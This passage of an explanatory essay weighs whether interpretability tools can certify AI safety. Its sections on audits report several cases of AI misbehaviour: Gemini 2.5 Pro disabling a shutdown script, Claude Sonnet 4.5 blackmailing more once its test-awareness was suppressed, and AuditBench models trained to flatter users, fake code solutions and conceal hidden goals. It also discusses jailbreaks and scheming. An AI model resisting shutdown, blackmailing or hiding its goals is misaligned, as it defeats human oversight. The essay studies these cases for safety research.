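plus some terms for biases and errors. The matrix W belongs to the head. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs in order of size and read the most important ones. With 200 active features at each token, there are 40,000 pairs for every head.

They also need to know which attention heads carried each connection in the graph. The number of possible routes through these heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. But they lost the transcoder's main advantage, because the effects of features through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and a connection may hold only for the exact prompt on which they measured it.

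On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for those heads only, Claude stopped copying the name and suggested common names for aunts instead.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads favoured tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. Claude's choice changed when the researchers weakened this feature on option B and added it to another option. They still couldn't fully explain how Claude identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid part of the computation.

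The method also turned up a mechanism that the researchers hadn't expected. They asked Claude whether a banana is yellow, and found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check simple sums. The researchers had thought that Claude would recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

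How much a head attends to one token depends on the other tokens, so a full explanation also has to cover the tokens that received less attention. Researchers still have to look for these effects by hand. To remove the "Sally" behaviour, they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

Training can make attention simpler to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. The researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution in its graphs. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

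### More faithful replacements

Olah's suggested remedy for unfaithful transcoders uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a layer would change if each input changed slightly. For the absolute-value layer, changing the first number affects only the first output. For the transcoder that memorised the list, it affects three. Training can therefore penalise the difference between the two tables:

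‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full tables would take a great deal of computation, but comparing their effects on random directions gives the same result on average. In the toy example, this penalty largely removed the feature for the memorised list. Olah presents the idea as very preliminary and doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition blurs the model's own table.

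*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

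These copies are a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they account for roughly half or more of all feature activity. They are also most of the features that reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity count separately.

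This is surprising, since researchers developed the method because single neurons were too hard to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, although its weaker ones are not. They also built a replacement from each layer's most active neurons plus one learned linear correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layers' activity less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model does.

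Transcoders still detected two-word phrases that neurons missed. For 76% of sampled phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase, while almost none of the best-matching neurons did. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases separately. Their Jacobian tests covered only small changes and one transcoder per layer, though the researchers report preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections in CLTs are also unfaithful.

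Faithfulness is hard to improve because the available measures can move in opposite directions. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes an attempt to train GPT-2's transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of predictions, improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) removed a part of training that helps transcoders work with the model's later layers. The reconstructed activity remained very accurate, but the predictions got worse.

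### From one prompt to every prompt

Even a perfectly faithful graph would describe the model's computation on only one prompt. To claim that a model never does something, researchers need connections that hold for every prompt. The fixed weights between a CLT's features seem to provide such connections, but most were hard to interpret, mainly because of interference.

Interference is unavoidable when millions of features share a few thousand dimensions. If 30 million features had random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them would be 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Each feature would also, by chance, have overlaps at least five times that strong with about 17 others. A list of the feature's strongest connections would mix these chance overlaps with real connections.

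Ameisen and colleagues saw this pattern in the 18-layer model. Many of the strongest connections of a game-naming feature had no clear link to games. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such a weight has no effect on that text but could matter on a prompt outside the sample.

To filter out the accidents, the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If a is the activity of the source, b the activity of the target and E an average over the text, the adjusted weight is

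weight × E[a · b] / E[b]

The game feature's connections then made much more sense. But the adjustment can make a tiny weight look important just because two features often appear together. It also misses suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero. The map would therefore not show a safeguard that reliably switches off a dangerous feature, or a feature that reliably switches off a safeguard.

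The fixed weights also leave out everything that travels through attention. They worked best for addition, where researchers could restrict the map to features that are active on sums. Researchers also used them to find that features for specific kinds of harm feed into Claude's general "harmful request" features. Both findings help explain how a CLT works across many prompts, but they don't establish whether the original model uses the same connections.

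### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can avoid the substitute by training a network that is readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks.

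For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

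The model could still do the task when the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but its performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit. There is no comparable guarantee that the parts of a model left out of an attribution graph don't matter.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. They therefore expected the model to misjudge long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A wrong account of the mechanism would probably have predicted different failures.

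Readable weights also help support claims that cover every prompt. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

The tests are still weaker than they could be. A stricter one, *causal scrubbing*, replaces a model's activity with activity from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the OpenAI researchers, says that the strongest measures available give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing method. The essay treats this as a reason to keep pursuing stricter tests. A sceptical reply argues that full human understanding is out of reach, because answering a question about a model also requires ruling out hidden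 structure elsewhere that would change the answer.

The larger obstacle is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They propose training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

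A bridged network is also a substitute for the original model, so researchers would have to show that the two use the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged network only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That might be practical for a frontier model, but its developers would first have to know which inputs lead the model to deceive.

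## Whether features help to detect harmful behaviour

A developer who only wants to catch more harmful behaviour than before doesn't need a certificate. They can tolerate missing concepts and rough labels if the features catch things that tools needing less compute miss. Of the serious alternatives, linear probes need the least compute, and they take very little to train once somebody has labelled examples.

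### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and by early 2025 it wanted evidence that this work would prove useful. It reasoned that if autoencoders will one day help to catch a deceptive AI, they should already make some practical task easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published the results of one test of this idea in March 2025.

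The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt with harmful intent still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak (wording that gets a model past its safeguards) and the model complied. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. The researchers added four jailbreaks, such as a role-play, to some of the harmful prompts, and wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

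The researchers expected features to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples only by accident. A classifier restricted to a few readable features should have to rely on essential concepts such as danger or violence, and so work better on new jailbreaks.

The opposite happened. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to classify familiar prompts almost perfectly. But these classifiers lost more accuracy on unfamiliar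 prompts than the linear probe did.

The team suspected that its dictionaries might lack features specific to chat, because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text. The researchers retrained dictionaries from scratch on chats, fine-tuned the existing ones, reset some features so that they could learn new concepts, and added the probe's own training prompts to the training data. Fine-tuning on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. None of these variants was clearly better than the others.

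The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the true activations. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, the score fell from 0.999 to 0.951 with the original dictionary and to 0.960 with a fine-tuned one. At those scores, the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 or 25 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that helps to recognise a disguised harmful request. Harmful intent is not an obscure concept in a chat model, so the coverage problem isn't confined to rare concepts.

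Lost information may be only part of the explanation. Even in a perfect dictionary, "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, because it depends partly on what the people writing the labels consider harmful. The dictionary might also represent accidental patterns in the training data as cleanly as it represents danger, in which case using only a few features would not favour the right ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes contributed, and they became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

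The features did help the researchers find flaws in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before the main comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, though the researchers thought they could have found the flaws in other ways.

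### What the team gave up

The team announced alongside these results that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research to understand and improve the autoencoders themselves. This was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the team kept autoencoders as a tool, expected them to remain useful in some situations, and said that other people should not all stop working on them. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them, and doubted that transcoders and other related methods would transform interpretability soon, if ever.

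The team also said its own test alone would not have been enough to change its plans. Other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. The researchers argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They planned instead to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

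A larger change came in December 2025 with Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are experiments on today's models that stand in for the real problem. The team also thought it had made tactical mistakes in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how well they traded reconstruction against sparsity, even though nobody knew what a slightly lower reconstruction error would allow an investigator to do.

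The team recommends trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to examine the network's internals. This worked because they could read the model's reasoning, which, as Lindsey notes, is less often possible with newer models.

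One argument for this approach is that human-level AI may arrive within two to five years. The team takes this possibility seriously enough to especially value work that produces results in that period. It accepts that people who are confident that human-level AI is much further away will find this argument less convincing.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

While Google DeepMind had tested one concept, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as whether a headline made the front page and whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

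With so many classifiers to compare, some feature-based one will beat the others on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose a method for each dataset without using the test results. They picked whichever method did best on separate validation data, recorded its test score, and checked whether adding feature-based classifiers to the options raised that score. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered average performance.

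The researchers had expected features to help when data are poor, because a short list of meaningful concepts makes it harder to learn spurious patterns. They tested this by cutting the training sets to as few as two examples, making one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and randomly mislabelling up to half of the examples. Features brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. For the mislabelled data, the researchers compared two fixed methods, because a validation set with wrong labels isn't a reliable basis for choosing between methods.

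In the last condition, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues studied was active in every language they tried. An inspector could not have told from the label "mentions of living rooms" whether the feature would work in other languages. So features can miss cases because they depend on the language, as well as because of absorption.

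An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for features at detecting biology-related misuse. It used each feature's highest activation in the prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets. On 19.6% of the datasets, feature-based classifiers outperformed probes that used only the last token. Against better probes, which learned how much weight to give each token, that figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on comparison with a weaker probe.

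There are exceptions. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which features detected personal information better, although they did worse on English-only text. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the feature was frequently right. By the majority vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe also revealed the problem, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

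### Steering and the problem of labels

Developers might also want to use features to change what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts at each of four places in the models. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. *AxBench* also tested detection.

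| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
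| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Features detect harmful behaviour poorly when researchers choose them by their published labels. Features from the same dictionaries do far better when researchers choose them using labelled examples, so most of the shortfall comes from the published labels. But dictionaries were meant to remove the need to collect examples of each concept, and someone who has those examples can do about as well by counting words.

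Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the features. An inspector therefore can't assume that a direction that detects a concept well is also good for steering the model towards it, or vice versa.

Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting is therefore the sensible way to get a model to talk about baseball, but it doesn't help against a tendency that the model hides or denies.

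In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results understate how well autoencoders can work. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their own questions. A feature that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on the feature's influence on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison, but worse than prompting.

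This is evidence that the labels are at least partly to blame. But the researchers started with the features and kept the good ones, while someone looking for a particular danger may find that the dictionary has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research.

### Searching for a hidden goal

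In all these experiments, researchers specified what the method should look for. In an alignment audit, investigators may know only that something could be wrong. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic simulated such an audit as a game, using the model described earlier that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Four teams that knew nothing about the model's goal tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three succeeded.

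Seth and Sankarapu count the game as a success for inspection because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without them. But the losing team also lacked the training data, so its failure doesn't show which kind of access mattered. Google DeepMind's team calls the game great work but points out that a small part of the winners' data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy way of searching text.

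AuditBench turns the idea into a repeatable experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

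The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools also worked without using the model's internals. One of them raised success to 58% by dropping the chat format and letting the model continue raw text from a variety of openings that a second AI supplied. Tools that read or change the model's activations did worse overall, and autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

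Features did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in only one of 16 attempts without tools and in eight with the autoencoder. It saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, and asked about policy until the bias appeared. But the researchers picked this case because a tool made a difference in it, and other tools did better on the same model. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to success in 14 attempts, and two prompting tools in 15.

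Some failures can't fairly be blamed on the features. On a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint of what the model was doing, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up the hint. The researchers also saw investigators fail to use evidence from other tools.

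The test also measured the features on only 50 general prompts, so it could miss behaviours that appear only in narrow circumstances. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals helped to reveal this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, it generated users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

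### Test-awareness and the system cards

The best-known practical use of these methods came in 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which made the result less reassuring. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the company's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability among its evaluations.

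According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features related to artificial or test-like situations activated when Sonnet read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed this kind of representation, Sonnet mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the new rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%. Sonnet was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models under the same treatment.

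Examining the model's internals was clearly useful here, because its clean test record had given the wrong impression and changing its activations corrected it. The autoencoders contributed less. Their features helped to show what the model was representing, but the most effective way to suppress that representation was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind also notes that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused the blackmail directly. The team doesn't believe that happened, but a higher rate of blackmail isn't enough to rule it out.

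Anthropic was still using autoencoders in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview assessment, it trained one at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used attribution to find the features that mattered, as on the Kobe Bryant prompt. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear largely to distinguish tests from real use. It had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considered the trend worth watching.

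Anthropic therefore still uses features. But these examples show what investigators found, and how much to trust an audit that finds no problem depends on how often the same tools miss one. AuditBench is useful because it gives such figures, even though its models are artificial.

### Whether losing to a probe matters

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing between acting on a concept that somebody has already specified, such as harmful intent, and finding out which concept matters, which a probe can't do. They concede that simpler tools are often better for acting on a specified concept, because a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activations it came from.

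Features also don't have to be very reliable to help researchers find hypotheses. A feature that misses some headlines about protest may still lead a researcher to suspect, correctly, that such headlines get more readers. The researcher can then check by labelling the headlines directly. On tasks like this, autoencoders produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found the autoencoders' hypotheses more helpful. Another study used features to examine the human preference data that developers use to train chat models, and found that people preferred toxic answers surprisingly often.

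The results on harmful intent, the 113 datasets and AxBench therefore don't refute Peng and colleagues, since each began with a known concept. Google DeepMind's team even agrees with them that autoencoders are good at discovery. AuditBench is a closer test of the claim, because the investigator doesn't know what it is looking for, and the autoencoders' results there were disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that ordinary probes could reveal most of the dataset flaws found with features. There is good evidence that features can turn up things nobody thought to look for, but it is much less clear that they do so better than other search methods in safety work.

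If the dictionary's features were the concepts that a model really uses, a short list of them ought to identify disguised harmful requests. The features tested did so less reliably than a probe with no interpretable parts, which is evidence against treating the dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even a perfect set of features might give a classifier only a mild advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

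Leo Gao of OpenAI argues differently in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, comparing today's shortcuts to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding would be especially valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour. It might also last longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it will stop working on a new kind of AI.

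The probing competitions have little bearing on this argument because it doesn't defend autoencoders in particular. The relevant question is whether explanations are becoming simpler and more faithful. Gao compares a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour, which needed over two dozen whole attention heads, with OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which do something of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. This is real progress, but the newer models are readable because OpenAI trained them to be, and Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

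Google DeepMind wants some researchers to keep pursuing complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and wants that work judged by what it achieves on tasks. One reader of its essay objected that nobody can judge the most important science this way in advance, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of theories they had not yet invented. That's a fair reason to fund some ambitious work, but not to rely on its results before they exist. A developer with a model to release next month has to use the tools available now.

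### What detection rates imply for a certificate

A failure to detect harmful behaviour weakens the case for a certificate more than a success strengthens it. Inspectors who claimed that a dictionary of features covers everything dangerous in a model would have to explain why it lost information about harmful requests, which is one of the first things anyone would check. A probe that detects those requests better doesn't support the claim, because it doesn't explain the rest of the model.

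Successful detection is only limited evidence that an AI is safe. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that detected 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Such probes would be useful to any developer, but training them required examples of deception, and the scores only measure how well they detect the kinds tested. Using the probes also requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors usually lack under current regulations.

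The AuditBench figures give a rough idea of how much reassurance an audit provides. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous. If an audit never accuses a safe model and catches 58% of dangerous ones, the best tool's rate, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous would fall from 10% to about 4.5%. The hardest type of model in the benchmark learned its behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate across tools on this type was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. Both detection rates are far below the 99.9% that Nanda suggested.

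Even these estimates overstate how well an audit would work in practice. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly suspect a model that has none. The investigator also gets credit if one of its ten guesses is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to work out which of the ten, if any, was right.

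## Whether finding no danger would show that a stronger system is safe

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, but in a real inspection nobody knows whether there is anything. If inspectors find no danger, certifying the stronger system as safe would require two more of the five premises. The absence premise is that when inspectors find no danger in what they have read, it contains none. The transfer premise is that this result also holds for the stronger system in the situations it will face.

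### What an empty search is worth

One confirmed dangerous mechanism proves that a model is dangerous, but finding none is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search was likely to find a danger if there was one.

Let d be the chance that the search flags a dangerous model, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by d/f, and an empty search multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). If a search catches 10% of dangerous models and falsely flags one safe model in a thousand, a finding multiplies the odds by 100, but an empty search multiplies them by only about 0.9. For an empty search to divide the odds by 100, the search would have to catch about 99% of dangerous models.

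Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. He also guesses that important abilities such as deception lie in the orderly part of a model, which researchers can hope to interpret, rather than in its long tail of odd rules and partly learned patterns. If he is right, d could be fairly high even when much of the model remains uninterpreted. But researchers can measure d only for dangers they know how to create, and dangers that arise naturally may be harder to find.

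Seth and Sankarapu compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and argue that such instruments increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They conclude that behavioural tests can't provide this evidence and that regulators need evidence from inside the model, but that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide it alone.

Inspectors might find it easier to search for lying in general than for a specific danger. An AI that plots against its developers will probably have to lie at some point, so a detector that caught every case of the model saying something it didn't believe would catch the plot too. Lies are also easier to study than plots, since researchers can produce plenty of examples of them. If such a detector never fired, inspectors would have good reason to think that the model wasn't deliberately lying.

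This relies on the detector, which would have to work on every subject, including those where people can't tell what the model believes. A model can also mislead people with true statements that leave something out. The model may also have nothing to lie about yet. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that an AI first seriously considers overthrowing its developers when it expects to succeed. Inspectors who examined it earlier could read all its thoughts correctly and find no plan to do so.

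### Proofs from an understood mechanism

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network's mechanism makes such proofs easier. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

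The attention head in these models attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the list 12, 49, 7, 50, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50, 23% to 49 and almost none to the others, and the model answers 50.

The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. This gives the exact answer, but it isn't feasible for a language model. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens.

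Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to check fewer cases. For example, they proved that they needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every such list that uses only a longer list's numbers and has the same largest and last numbers, it must be right on the longer list too.

They also had to deal with parts of the model they didn't understand. Interpretability researchers often set such parts to their average activity and check that the model still works. In a proof, researchers have to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm the model's accuracy most. This is the right standard for claiming that a danger is absent, because it doesn't assume that unexplained parts are harmless.

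| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking even these | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining two quantities | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last two rows depends on knowing that one of the quantities barely varies. Using that knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation. More generally, the guarantees were tighter for models that the explanation fitted more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. Researchers could use these proofs to test whether an explanation is faithful without already knowing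 the model's true steps, which the usual scores for attribution graphs don't allow.

The guarantees are still loose. The second proof shows only that the model fails on at most 4.7% of lists, which is about 60 times the true rate. Shorter proofs give even looser guarantees, and a large model would need a proof that is extremely short compared with the number of possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small, unexplained errors. If 100 components each add an error of size 1 and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it rules out that all the errors are in the same direction. The problem gets worse when one component's output feeds into the next. In the small transformers, approximating each of several matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger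 than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a neural network. AI systems that write proofs could save a lot of work, but they can't find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for a typical-case argument, which treats unexplained errors as unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This is reasonable for ordinary noise, but the parts of a hidden mechanism work together, so treating the unexplained parts as unrelated comes close to assuming that there is no hidden mechanism.

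The method also needs a formal definition of what the model should do, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "does not cause a catastrophe". Even with a definition, the bound that Gross and colleagues proved is on average accuracy over all lists, and a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy still permits a disastrous answer on one list in a thousand.

### A certificate that uses a sparse autoencoder

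*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) presents a mathematical certificate for real language models that uses sparse autoencoders. The certificate puts an upper limit on a model's average error in predicting text, so it is much narrower than a certificate of safety.

They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. First they process some calibration text and collect a pool of every feature that is ever among the 64 most active. They then test the model on N new passages.

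Their loss is the average number of bits by which the model is surprised at each token. This could be infinite if the model gave the right token a probability of zero, so they mix its predictions with a little random guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a smoothing parameter α, a probability p becomes (1 − α)p + α/V. All losses then lie in a range of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

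R(M) ≤ R̂(h) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

The terms are as follows:

- R(M) is the original model's true average loss on text of the kind sampled.
- R̂(h) is the measured loss when the model runs on a reconstruction that uses only features in the pool.
- ε̂ is the average measured gap between the original model's loss and its loss with the full reconstruction.
- η̂ is the share of test passages that need a feature from outside the pool. Multiplying it by Δ assumes the largest possible change in loss on each of them.
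- The last two terms allow for the chance that the N passages were unusually favourable.

The original model's loss can't exceed the substitute's by more than the differences between the two, which ε̂ and Δη̂ estimate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the three measured quantities. This is a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Each estimate fails with probability at most δ/3, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

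For GPT-2's vocabulary and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the range is

Δ = log₂(1 + 0.9 × 50,257/0.1) ≈ 18.8 bits

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the two sampling terms add up to about 83/√N bits. With 10,000 passages, they total about 0.8 bits, which is small enough to give a useful limit on average loss.

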